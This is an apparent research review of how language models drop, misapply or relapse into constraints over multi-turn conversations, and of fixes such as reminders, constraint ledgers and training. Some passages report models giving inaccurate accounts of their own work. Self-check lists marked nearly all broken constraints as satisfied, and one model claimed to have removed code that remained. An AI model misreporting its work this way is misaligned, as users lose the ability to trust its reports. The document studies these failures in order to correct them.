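An assistant might suggest a steakhouse four turns after the user mentioned a vegetarian guest. It may have lost track of the guest, or it may be able to repeat the constraint if asked but fail to check the menu against it. It may also have prioritized a later request, such as "make it more special", over the constraint. These causes call for different fixes, and the evidence for them differs.

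A model loses access to a constraint when the message containing it no longer fits in the text the model can read. This may explain part of the fall in SEQUOR's test with one constraint, because Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long for a model. It can't explain the last row of the table, because in those conversations the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

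Models can also neglect text that is still in their context. In Laban and colleagues' summary task, the user added two documents per turn. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations pointed to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for documents from turns 2 and 3.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models could still state the constraints they were breaking. Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources or a minimum sample size. Seven models wrote a proposal and then revised it over several turns. In one condition, the user only said "Continue." In another, the user pressed for more with requests like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

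After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation, so that the test wouldn't remind the model of the constraints in the original. Kruthof published 2,146 runs and analysed 2,116 after removing leftovers from a pilot. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate, and cut-off replies from one model explain most of the shortfall. Because the brief was still in the conversation, the result shows that the model could find and repeat the constraints when asked, not that it remembered them as a person would.

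The next table gives the share of runs under pressure in which a model restated the constraints correctly but its proposal stretched or broke at least one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged all of these proposals, so GPT-5.4 also judged its own.

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
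| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

These rates overstate the problem. Opus judged that 91.1% of the failing proposals had only stretched a constraint. Some would have failed even without pressure. In a check of individual turns, 42.1% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals failed at turn 1, before the user had pressed for anything, and 78.9% failed at turn 2.

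The human ratings are more convincing. Raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single reply and 36.6% of those written under pressure. Pressure also mattered more than the number of turns, since scores for keeping to the constraints were about a third of a point lower (out of 4) under pressure than when the user said only "Continue."

The models' own checks were unreliable. Their final messages were supposed to include a checklist of the constraints. Of the 229 stretched or broken constraints that appeared in these checklists, the models marked 223 as satisfied and none as broken. A user who asks "Did you keep to my budget?" may therefore get a confident yes about a plan that exceeds it.

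Some of these failures could be reasonable readings of an unclear request, since a user who says "Add one more component" may accept a higher cost. But the models had instructions to keep to the original brief, and they almost never raised the conflict. They tried to renegotiate a constraint only twice across the 282 cases where a proposal departed from one.

Models can keep to a length limit even when a question invites a long answer, but they do so less often when other turns separate the limit from the question. In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) told models to answer in at most five sentences, then asked for something long, such as the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time when the limit and the question came in the same message, and 63% of the time when several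 turns about other things separated them. GPT-4o-mini fell from 93% to 24%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 96% to 89%. Both versions invited a long answer, so the difference must come from the intervening turns. Models didn't do consistently worse in longer conversations than in shorter ones.

In long conversations about restaurant bookings, GPT-4o-mini still picked out the right date, time and party size 84% of the time. Retrieving a detail when that is the whole task seems much easier than following an old rule while doing something else.

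A model can also fail to find an answer that fits a constraint it knows and is under no pressure to ignore. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, studied this with a different benchmark, confusingly called DRIFT-BENCH. It has 816 logic, scheduling and seating puzzles in which the user adds one to three constraints per turn for four to ten turns. At each turn, a solver (a program that can prove whether a set of constraints has a solution) checks whether the assistant's record of the constraints is consistent and whether its answer satisfies that record.

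Kawada tested four open-weight models. When the solver found a problem, the model got up to two chances to fix it. In 98–100% of the remaining errors, the model's record was consistent, but its answer violated a constraint in it. For example, a scheduling assistant could have "Bob is not on Tuesday" on its list and still put Bob on Tuesday. Inconsistent records were rare partly because every puzzle has a solution at every turn, so a record could become inconsistent only if the model misread something.

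Puzzle difficulty seems to explain these errors better than forgetting, which is how Kawada describes them. Models received a list of the constraints with each message. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, got 87.2% of turns right in scheduling but only 36.3% in seating. Both kinds of puzzle ended with 11 to 13 constraints on average, so forgetting should have affected them about equally. Seating people around a table is harder because each placement affects the others.

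The same model's accuracy fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. Compounding also explains much of that fall. If a model had an independent 93% chance of satisfying the constraints from each turn, it would satisfy those from all ten turns about 48% of the time. Jia and colleagues' results also suggest that some constraints are hard to carry out. Models did best at including or avoiding particular content and worst at keeping track of words or characters across a whole reply.

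Forgetting in the strict sense has the least support of the three causes in conversations of ordinary length. The other two often look the same to a user, but a tester can tell them apart by removing the pressure, such as a request for something special. If the assistant still suggests the steakhouse, it is failing to apply the constraint.

### Whether models misread the user

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the drop that Laban and colleagues found. They argue that training prepares models for an average user, so models misread the way a particular person reveals information. A user who adds another detail may be unhappy with the last answer, but the model takes the message as approval. On this account, the drop doesn't come from a lack of capability, and answering early is a sensible response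 to training that rewards helpfulness and discourages evasive replies.

They split success into two parts:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) *P*(*I* | *C*)

A model's reply depends on how well it infers the user's request from the conversation and how well it carries out a request it understands. In tests, GPT-5.2 solved more than 90% of tasks from a single message but only 48.5% in conversation. If it never gave a right answer after misreading a request, it would have understood the user in little more than half of the conversations.

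Their best evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which scored 53.6% in conversation. Adding a tool that stored and retrieved facts about the user raised this only to 56.5%, while adding a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, raised it to 73.9%. The difference between these gains is good evidence against forgetting as the main cause. The researchers had also put the details in a logical order, so jumbled details don't explain the drop.

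The evidence that models misread *individual* users is much weaker. The mediator learned its rules from five examples per task, all from the same kind of simulated user. One rule is to collect every number the user has given and ignore the assistant's replies, which would help with almost any user. The mediator was also a language model reading the same conversation, so its success shows that the conversation contained the information and that a model could extract it when told to.

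Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model could recover. That may be true of real users, but in these tests the user has revealed everything by the end. Laban and colleagues' models did almost as well when given the same details in a list as they did on the original request. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on sharded tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

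The loss varies more than Liu and colleagues suggest. They say that models of very different ability all lost about 60% of their score in Laban and colleagues' results, but that figure is the share the models kept, which ranged from 51% to 66%. Other tests show a wider spread. In *SCB* (2026), a test of voice assistants, one Gemini 2.5 Flash model fell from 85.0% with the full request to 55.0% in conversation, while GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70.0% to 76.6%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that spreading the same details over several turns lowered scores by only 1.5 points on factual questions without a search tool.

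The formula also assumes that once a model knows what the user wants, the rest of the conversation makes no difference. Kruthof's results count against this, since the models could state the constraints but still wrote proposals that broke them. Those proposals were open-ended, though, and the result may not hold for a maths problem.

Two experiments could help settle the dispute. In the first, the model would write out the user's full request before answering a sharded task. If it often got the request wrong, Liu and colleagues would be right that it misreads users. If it got the request right but still answered wrongly, it would be failing to apply the constraints. The second would give the mediator rules learned from one person's conversations and test it on another person's. If individual habits are the problem, those rules should help much less than rules learned from the second person's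 own conversations.

Liu and colleagues object that the simulated user in these tests never corrects a wrong assumption. A real person who was wrongly shown three steakhouses would probably say so, and the assistant might then recover more often than the tests suggest.

### Which drops have shrunk

Newer models seem better at keeping to constraints the user has stated outright. On SEQUOR's test with one constraint, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from March 2026, lost less than half as much accuracy as the average model. In Kruthof's tests, with Opus as the judge, pressure lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score for keeping to the constraints by 0.70 points out of 4, but GPT-5.4's by only 0.01. The models also come from different companies and vary in size, so age may not be the only reason.

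Progress is less evident on requests that arrive in pieces. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, when given a single message, but lower in conversation. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested five models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop in scores from single messages to conversations still depended on the model and the task. Models with better single-message scores didn't necessarily hold up better in conversation, so developers can't use those scores to choose an assistant for long exchanges.

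## Why withdrawn and rejected changes still shape answers

An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by following a constraint that has ended or a suggestion the user rejected. In 2026, three groups of researchers measured how models handle such changes, and their results suggest that this failure has more than one cause.

### Revising a detail or switching task

Tack and colleagues tested nine models on conversations in which the user revealed two details late, revised two and switched task twice. On school maths, GPT 5.5 got 99.0% right when the final request came in a single message and 80.5% in conversation. On software tasks, its score fell less, from 86% to 80%. The researchers also tested each kind of change separately.

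| GPT 5.5's accuracy (%) | School maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two late details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Two revisions lowered GPT 5.5's score by only 2 to 4 points on three sets of tasks and raised it on the fourth, even though a revision leaves the old value in the conversation, where the model could mistakenly use it again. Switching tasks lowered its score most in maths and database queries, while late details lowered it most in research. There were only 100 database tasks, 100 research tasks and 50 software tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Chance may also explain why GPT 5.5 did worse on database queries after two switches than after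 all six changes.

A follow-up with GPT 5.1 helps explain why switching was hard. After each turn in a maths conversation, the researchers asked the model what the user currently wanted, and a second model scored its answer.

| Kind of change | Correct after one change | Correct after two |
|---|---|---|
| Late detail | 99% | 98% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% |
| Task switch | 89% | 82% |

GPT 5.1 nearly always identified the current number, but after two switches it got the user's request wrong almost one time in five. A revision replaces one value, whereas after a switch the model has to work out which of the details the user has given still apply. Models also did worse when the user revealed or revised something after a switch than when the answer came immediately after it.

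The number of messages seems to matter less than the number of changes. In tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.1 got 87.0% of the maths problems right with one change of each kind over four turns. It got 87.5% when they repeated messages to stretch the conversation to seven turns, but 82.0% when they used the extra turns for three more changes. Reasoning before each reply didn't help on the conversations with six changes, where it scored 82.0% with reasoning and 83.0% without.

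Three models (GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3) solved none of the software tasks in conversation. The test's limit on tool calls probably explains these zeros more than outdated requests do. Fewer than 4% of calls edited or ran code, and the rest read or searched files. GPT 5.1 solved 50% of the tasks when the user only revealed details late and 62% when the user only revised them, but none once the user switched tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, which had 200 calls per turn, solved 76% of the tasks both in a single message and in conversation.

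### A suggestion the user rejects

Chen and colleagues used their branching test to compare uninterrupted conversations with ones that added neutral questions, a rejected suggestion or an accepted one. In their purchase example, a chef's four bags of onions cost $300, and two would cost $150. If the user rejects the change to two bags and the model still answers $150, that is a sign that it used the rejected number.

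Across eight models, average accuracy was 91.7% when the original task came in one message and 55.4% in the uninterrupted conversation, a drop of 36.3 points. Adding the neutral questions lowered it by another 4.4 points. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the uninterrupted conversation after a rejected suggestion and 5.6 points lower after an accepted one. Compared with the neutral version, which has the same number of extra messages, a rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points and an accepted one by only 1.1.

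These averages hide large differences between kinds of task.

| Average accuracy (%) | Uninterrupted | Neutral questions | Suggestion rejected | Suggestion accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 64.1 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Programming | 74.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| Database queries | 38.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| Function calls | 45.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |

A rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by 9 points more than neutral questions did in maths, and by 7 points more in database queries. With function calls, it made almost no difference. In programming, the neutral questions did more harm than the rejected suggestion. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy, for example, fell from 88% to 58% after neutral questions but only to 81% after a rejection. The questions were about a function's name and offered no alternative, so confusion over which name to use is unlikely to have caused the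 drop. The programming results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of rejected suggestions.

The revised tasks weren't noticeably harder than the originals, since accuracy was almost the same (90.9%) when they were stated directly in one message. Chen and colleagues then put the suggestion and the user's decision in the same message as the task. A rejection lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and an acceptance by 5.7, even though there were no earlier turns to keep track of.

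Awkward wording may have caused some of these errors. In the onion example, the single message states that the chef bought four bags, adds "The chef bought 2 bags of onions" as a last-minute thought, and then accepts it with "Okay, let's do that". A model could reasonably read this as a second purchase and answer $450.

The wrong answers give more direct evidence. The researchers looked at ten models' wrong replies after a suggestion, counting only cases where the model had answered correctly in the uninterrupted conversation. When the user rejected the suggestion, 59.6% of these replies contained the rejected content. When the user accepted it, 31.0% contained the content that the user had replaced. Both figures may overstate confusion, because they would also count replies that mentioned the rejected or replaced content only to dismiss it.

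Two of the errors are clear-cut, however. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the user suggests raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then rejects the idea. After 20 tasks each, Jairus has earned $6 more, but GPT-5.6 Luna used the rejected rate and answered $8. In the other, the user accepts raising a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 paycheck. Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and reported $720 left over instead of $696.

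The first rejected suggestion lowers scores the most, but later ones lower them further. Four fairly small open models averaged 47.6% on uninterrupted conversations, 32.2% after one rejected suggestion and 26.8% after four. Four pairs of neutral questions lowered their average only to 39.5%. If someone planning a dinner considers and rejects Sunday, Monday and lunchtime, the assistant may therefore be more likely to get the booking wrong, even though the plan never changed.

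### A constraint the user withdraws

Zhu studied constraints that were set and later withdrawn. In each test, the user asks for a program and then for several extra named, empty functions. The user later cancels one of them by name. The cancelled function would do nothing, so if it still appears in the program, the earlier request is almost certainly the reason.

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, included the cancelled function.

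| Extra functions requested | Relapse rate when the user cancels at once | Relapse rate when unrelated messages come first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.403 |

When there were eight extra functions and one was cancelled, the model had to write seven nearly identical functions and leave out an eighth just like them, which may be harder than leaving out one of two.

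Relapse began as soon as the user withdrew the constraint. In tests where the user requested the program at that point, the relapse rate was 0.233. Adding more messages after the withdrawal made no detectable difference, so the model evidently wasn't obeying at first and then drifting back to an old habit.

Some of the programs contained the cancelled function next to a comment that the model had removed it. In another case, the model told the user it had left the function out, but the function was still there. A user who read only the explanation would think the withdrawal had worked.

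Two stronger models never relapsed on this test. Qwen3-max, a larger model in the same family, had 600 attempts, and Kimi K2.7 Code, from another company, had 594. Their true relapse rates are therefore probably no higher than about 0.5%.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have offered several explanations for these errors, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Prediction |
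|---|---|
| The model treats anything mentioned as still in effect | A rejected or withdrawn idea causes errors even in a single message |
| The model copies its earlier replies | Errors disappear when there are no earlier replies |
| The conversation has become too long | Any extra message causes more errors |
| Old values compete with new ones | Errors increase with the number of old values and often return one of them |

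Chen and colleagues favour the idea that models treat whatever they read as still in effect, and their single-message tests support it. In maths, a rejected suggestion lowered average accuracy by 8.6 points when it appeared in a single message. In conversation, it lowered accuracy by 9.0 points more than neutral questions did. Because the two figures are close, the conversation itself seems to add little to this error.

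Listing withdrawn constraints under a "do not follow" heading had a similar effect in Varshney and Yadav's tests, where it raised Llama 3.1 8B's relapse rate from 0.148 to 0.380. But Zhu found that a one-sentence reminder of the withdrawal lowered Qwen3-8B's relapse rate from 0.135 to 0.087, even though it named the cancelled function again. An irrelevant note of similar length had no such effect. The two tests used different models, constraints and wording, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

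Copying from earlier replies can't explain all of the errors. Zhu's scripts contained only user messages, so Qwen3-8B had no earlier program to copy when it included the cancelled function. Chen and colleagues used single messages, so there were no earlier replies to copy there either.

An assistant's earlier replies can make its later answers worse in ordinary conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that a model's early misreading of a request can persist after the user has corrected it. In one test, a separate model inferred what the user wanted. When it could see the assistant's replies, the final answers were worse on two of three kinds of task than without the separate model, and telling it to ignore the replies didn't eliminate the difference. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so the effect may usually be smaller. *Do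 LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing the assistant's earlier replies restored some of the accuracy that models lost in maths conversations.

Both studies are more relevant to the 36-point drop when details arrive gradually than to the extra harm from a rejected suggestion. Copying explains only part of even that larger drop, since Li, Li and colleagues gained very little by replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

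Conversation length explains relapse even less well. Tack and colleagues' repeated messages did no harm, and Zhu's extra messages after a withdrawal didn't increase relapse. In Varshney and Yadav's tests, Llama 3.1 8B's persistence fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth, but its relapse rate stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 after every edit. The model dropped more active constraints as the conversation went on but didn't return to more of the old ones, so what explains dropped constraints doesn't necessarily explain relapse.

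A more specific form of the argument that models have too much context is that old values compete with new ones. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, older information interfered more with recall of newer information than the other way round. When this caused errors, the models often gave early values, and more than 97% of wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that as a value is updated more times, models' wrong answers shift from recent versions to much older ones.

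If this explanation is right, a user who moves a dinner from Friday to Saturday should have little trouble, but one who changes the date ten times might get a table for the first day they mentioned. That fits Tack and colleagues' tests, where two revisions did little harm. Zhu's results fit only loosely, because the extra functions were separate requirements rather than successive versions of one. The explanation also doesn't show why the first rejected suggestion did more harm than the next three together.

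### Losing track or failing to obey

Yang argues that when instructions change, models fail mainly because they lose track of which ones still apply. Tack and colleagues' results on task switches fit that view, since GPT 5.1 often couldn't state the user's current request.

Varshney and Yadav found that a model can record that a constraint has ended and still follow it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out the constraint state before each reply. On conversations like those in its training, the model got the whole record right in 92% of turns, including the tombstones that mark ended constraints. But its relapse rate on those conversations rose from 0.110 before training to 0.258.

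Training the model only to follow constraints in single messages also raised relapse from 0.130 to 0.164 on a test that included unfamiliar kinds of constraint. Training a model to follow active constraints better can evidently make it less likely to drop withdrawn ones.

Relapse and similar errors therefore probably involve more than one kind of failure. A model may lose track of the current task, or it may correctly record that a constraint has ended and still act on it. Chen and colleagues' results don't show which of these happens after a rejected suggestion. Asking the models to state the current number of onion bags before calculating the price would help to distinguish them. If the models wrote "four" and then calculated with two, they would have recorded the right number but failed to use it, and a better record alone wouldn't fix that.

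### Where stronger models still fail

The problem has almost disappeared in strong models when a user cancels a small programming requirement by name. In Chen and colleagues' programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 85% or above in all four versions of the conversation. The researchers suggest that training on coding conversations may explain this success, which didn't extend to other kinds of task.

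Tests with larger software projects also show that replaced or cancelled requirements don't generally worsen results. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and agent software on five tasks based on real code changes. Each task had several histories that ended with the same requirements. The agents read the whole history before starting, so they had no earlier code of their own to revise.

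| History of the requirements | Average success |
|---|---|
| Stated once | 78.8% |
| Stated twice | 75.8% |
| Split across messages | 77.7% |
| Old requirement replaced | 81.1% |
| Temporary requirement cancelled | 80.3% |

The agents did no worse on average when a requirement had been replaced or cancelled. But of 100 sets of runs that succeeded when the requirements were given once, 35 failed on at least one of the other four histories. Simple repetition caused 19 failures, more than replacement (8) or cancellation (13).

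Wu and colleagues conclude that how requirements reach their final form can change which attempts succeed. But an agent with an independent 10% chance of failing each run would fail at least one of four runs about 34% of the time. Without repeated runs of the same history for comparison, much of the result could be ordinary variation. Still, there were real relapses. In one task, an agent kept handling a missing password-like secret the old way after the user had explicitly replaced that behaviour.

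Newer models still make mistakes when an old or rejected number could be used in a calculation. On Chen and colleagues' maths problems, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 77% in the uninterrupted conversation to 62% after a rejected suggestion, and from 95% to 84% when the task, suggestion and rejection came in one message. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65% in conversation with or without the rejected suggestion, but in a single message the rejection lowered its score from 95% to 89%. Overall ability is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle a user who considers a change and decides against it.

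Long conversations with many kinds of change remain difficult too. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one kind of task, the user changes several prices, sometimes back to an earlier value, and the model has to use the latest price and recalculate everything that depends on it. GPT-5.5 did best overall but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. That figure covers six skills, and the researchers selected tasks that were difficult for models, so it doesn't measure how often models relapse into using withdrawn information. Still, the result means that a model's success at cancelling one named function is weak evidence that it can keep a long, frequently revised plan up to date.

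## Repairs: reminders, ledgers and training

Developers can try to fix dropped constraints and relapse by adding reminders to the conversation, keeping a record of the current constraints outside the model, or retraining the model. Reminders are the easiest to try because they change only the text the model reads.

### Repeating what the user said

Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder in their sharding experiments. In the *recap* condition, the user reveals the details one at a time as usual, then repeats them all in an extra message at the end. In the *snowball* condition, each new message repeats every earlier detail before adding the next. GPT-4o averaged about 59 out of 100 in ordinary sharded conversations, 65 with the snowball and 77 with the recap. It scored 93 when the whole request came in one message.

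The recap worked better but is harder to use, because an assistant can't tell which message will be the user's last. A program could add the snowball automatically at every turn, but each message would be longer than the one before. Even with the recap, which put every detail in the last message, the model did much worse than with a single message.

Both reminders suit conversations where the user only adds details. At turn 6 of the dinner conversation, a reminder that repeated everything would include Friday, the map links and the $40 cap, along with the remarks that ended them. A useful reminder would cover only the active constraints, which requires working out which ones are still active.

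Tack and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with GPT 5.5 on database queries. In the *prompt recap*, each message from the second turn on ends by telling the model to list all the conditions that apply before it answers. The *oracle recap* supplies the correct list, which the researchers know because they built the conversation. For example, after a user asks for a count instead of a list, the oracle recap states that the goal is to count the customers who opened accounts, that the customers must be women born before 1950, and that the district is Sokolov. If the user has revised a value, only the latest version appears.

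Both recaps helped, and the oracle recap helped more. In conversations with two task switches, it raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. Supplying the current request therefore recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The rest may come from the old requests, which remained in the conversation and could still influence the query. With only 100 tasks, the five-point gap could be partly due to chance, but accuracy also stayed below 80% with the other combinations of changes.

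The oracle recap can help diagnose errors, but developers can't deploy it because a real assistant has no answer key. The nearest practical equivalent is the mediator in Liu, Zhu and colleagues' tests, which helped GPT-4o-mini by rewriting the conversation as one complete request. It requires an extra model call before each reply, and the assistant depends on the rewrite being correct. If the mediator turns "just this once, sort by distance" into a lasting rule, the assistant will keep sorting by distance.

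Those tests also contained no withdrawals or rejected suggestions, so the mediator could succeed by collecting everything the user had said. For the dinner, it would have to leave some of that out.

### Compiling the active constraints

An external *ledger* keeps the constraint state in a separate program, which uses it to decide what the model reads. Zhu's system, ReBIND, goes further than a reminder because it replaces the conversation with a fresh specification. In one example, the user asks for a function that makes palindromes, requests five extra empty functions, and then cancels one called `sanitize_args`. ReBIND converts this into a task heading and a numbered list:

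1. Write the palindrome function and pass its tests.
2. Use only Python's standard library.
3. Define the four extra functions that the user still wants.

ReBIND gives each extra function its own number. `sanitize_args` never appears in the model's input, so nothing there prompts the model to include it. Across all the tests that varied the number of extra functions, Qwen3-8B wrote 2,968 programs from compiled specifications with no relapses.

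Zhu also compared ReBIND with simpler repairs that had the same budget of 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and three attempts per task.

| Repair | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| Retry after errors, with a checker that can't see cancellations | 0.250 |
| Retry after errors, with a checker that can see them | 0.025 |
| Compile the active constraints before the first attempt | 0.000 |

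The headline gain of 0.192 compares the first and last methods on the tasks where both produced code that the checkers could parse. This comparison overstates the benefit of compilation because the first checker could not detect relapses. Giving the checker information about cancellations removed nine-tenths of the relapses, even when the model still received the original conversation. On matched tasks, compiling the constraints in advance lowered the rate by only a further 0.012. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping an accurate record and checking replies against it.

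Compilation has several drawbacks. ReBIND used 1.49 times as many tokens per finished task, about 39,000 instead of 26,000. In a separate comparison without retries, 6.0% of its replies contained code that a program couldn't read, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary conversation, and its average score for meeting the active constraints fell by 0.034 out of 1. Even if every unreadable reply counted as a relapse, ReBIND would still have relapsed less often.

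A stronger model may not benefit from these repairs. Kimi K2.7 Code never relapsed even without them. In a small trial, 20% of its replies were empty with compiled specifications, compared with 2% without, so Zhu abandoned that part of the experiment. Developers should measure relapse before adding a repair.

More elaborate repairs didn't help either. One version of ReBIND chose a fix for each kind of error, such as restating a missed constraint at the end of the specification or supplying the first characters of the reply. Its programs passed 89.3% of the time, compared with 91.0% when the model just retried from an error report. Both versions used compiled specifications, which left few errors to fix.

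Replacing the conversation also removes anything the ledger doesn't record. If a user says "make the second restaurant's description shorter", a list of constraints won't show which restaurant came second. An assistant could keep its latest reply alongside the specification, but that reply might contain map links the user no longer wants. Zhu's tests avoid this problem because they contain no earlier replies. They also name every cancelled function, so the results don't show how well a ledger would handle "forget that".

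### When mentioning the old rule helps

A short note is an easier way to tell a model that a constraint has ended. Zhu added different notes to the same conversations and had Qwen3-8B write one program for each version.

| What the model read | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.135 |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note | 0.140 |
| The conversation and a note that the user had cancelled the function | 0.087 |
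| The conversation and a note saying what to do instead | 0.047 |
| The compiled specification alone | 0.000 |

The cancellation note reduced relapses by about a third, and the note with a replacement instruction reduced them by about two-thirds. The second note said the model no longer needed the function and should define no extra functions except those still required. Both notes had almost no effect on how well the programs met the other constraints. But the evidence for the cancellation note is fairly weak, because one of Zhu's two statistical checks fell short of the usual threshold after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

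The "do not follow" list in Varshney and Yadav's tests had the opposite effect, raising Llama 3.1 8B's relapse rate to 0.380, compared with 0.130 in ordinary conversation and 0.148 with a list of only the active constraints. They conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule prompts a small model to follow it, but Zhu's cancellation note also mentioned a withdrawn rule.

Several differences could explain this. Zhu's note is a complete sentence about one function, while the "do not follow" list can contain several rules negated only by the heading. Some of those rules are themselves prohibitions, so if a user lifts a ban on commas, the entry amounts to "do not follow: use no commas", which is easy to misread. The list also contains superseded constraints, so a 100-word limit might appear there while an 80-word limit appears among the active rules.

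Repetition may matter too. Zhu's model was given the note once, just before writing its only program. Varshney and Yadav added the list to every message for up to eight turns, and any relapse stayed in the conversation as an example for later replies. A fairer test would give one model the same withdrawn constraint as a sentence and as a list entry, and try each form both once and at every turn.

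Other evidence suggests that mentioning an ended constraint isn't always harmful. Varshney and Yadav trained one version of Llama to write a state that included the ended constraints and another to write only the active ones. The first relapsed at a rate of 0.254 and the second at 0.276, a difference small enough to be chance. How the model learned to use the record probably matters, as well as which words the record contains.

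Until someone separates these causes, the safest choice is to record ended constraints in the ledger but leave them out of the text the model reads. If the original messages have to stay, a developer could try adding a note about what to do now. For the dinner, "Give each restaurant's name and address only" would exclude map links without mentioning them.

The active-only list raised Llama's persistence from 0.799 to 0.877 but did not reduce relapse, perhaps because the old requests were still in the conversation. ReBIND removed those requests and eliminated relapse, although its simpler constraints may also have been easier to drop.

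### A ledger the user can see

All these repairs depend on an accurate record, and the user is the best person to correct it. If a panel beside the dinner conversation still showed "up to $40 each" at turn 6, the user could cross it out. The restaurant list alone wouldn't reveal that mistake.

*Repair as Representational Work* bases its proposal for a user-confirmed ledger on 18 public accounts of building software with AI. In one account, an assistant stopped following a rule about how to store money, and the user noticed only because fractions of a cent appeared in the program. The user understood very little of the code and would probably have missed an error with no visible effect.

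It requires that the user confirm each entry and control the record, and that each entry come with a check that a program can rerun. When a later version fails the check, the assistant must report the problem in terms of what the user can observe, such as "the approval dialog is gone".

The paper compares these requirements with the documentation, as of July 2026, for ten features in commercial coding tools and for two research prototypes. None met all four. The commercial features store instructions or memories, but their documentation doesn't describe a check for each one or a warning when the assistant breaks it. The prototypes run checks, but they require the user to write a file of rules, and they report failures in terms of code. The comparison relies on documents, so a tool might do more than its documentation describes.

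In a small test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 each received a rule about storing money as whole cents, then either an unrelated request or a request to reorganise the code. The rule survived in all 23 trials where the researcher could judge the outcome. These were short conversations about a single file, so the result is weak evidence about long projects. But if losses are rare, reminding the model of every rule at every turn wastes effort, and a check that warns of the occasional loss may be more useful.

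The proposal has not been implemented or tested with users. Reading and confirming entries would take effort, and a row of ticks might make people check replies less carefully, as answering questions seemed to do in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The panel would also mislead users if the assistant recorded a withdrawal correctly and then ignored it, so the checks have to test the reply as well as the record.

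### Teaching a model to obey its own record

Varshney and Yadav first tried a repair that required no training. They told Llama 3.1 8B to write out the active and withdrawn constraints before each reply, much as the prompt recap did with GPT 5.5. Across 240 conversations, persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587, relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162, and the share of conversations without any error fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. The model's record was fully correct in 0.3% of turns. It omitted rules, confused one kind of rule with another, treated details of the task as constraints, and always left the list of withdrawn constraints empty.

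GPT 5.5 is much more capable than Llama, which probably explains most of the difference. The instructions also differed. Llama had to write its record in a strict computer-readable format, while GPT 5.5 could list the conditions in its own words. A wrong record can be worse than none, because the model may then follow its own mistakes.

StateWise, the method that Varshney and Yadav developed in response, trains the model in three stages.

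In the first stage, the model learns from about 9,200 examples of three tasks: following constraints in a single message, summarising a conversation as a constraint state, and writing a reply from the correct state. The replies come from the model before this training, and checkers keep only those that satisfy every active constraint.

In the second stage, the model writes both the state and the reply for new conversations. A program keeps a turn only if the state is exactly right, the reply meets every active constraint and there is no relapse. The model then trains on the 9,920 turns that passed.

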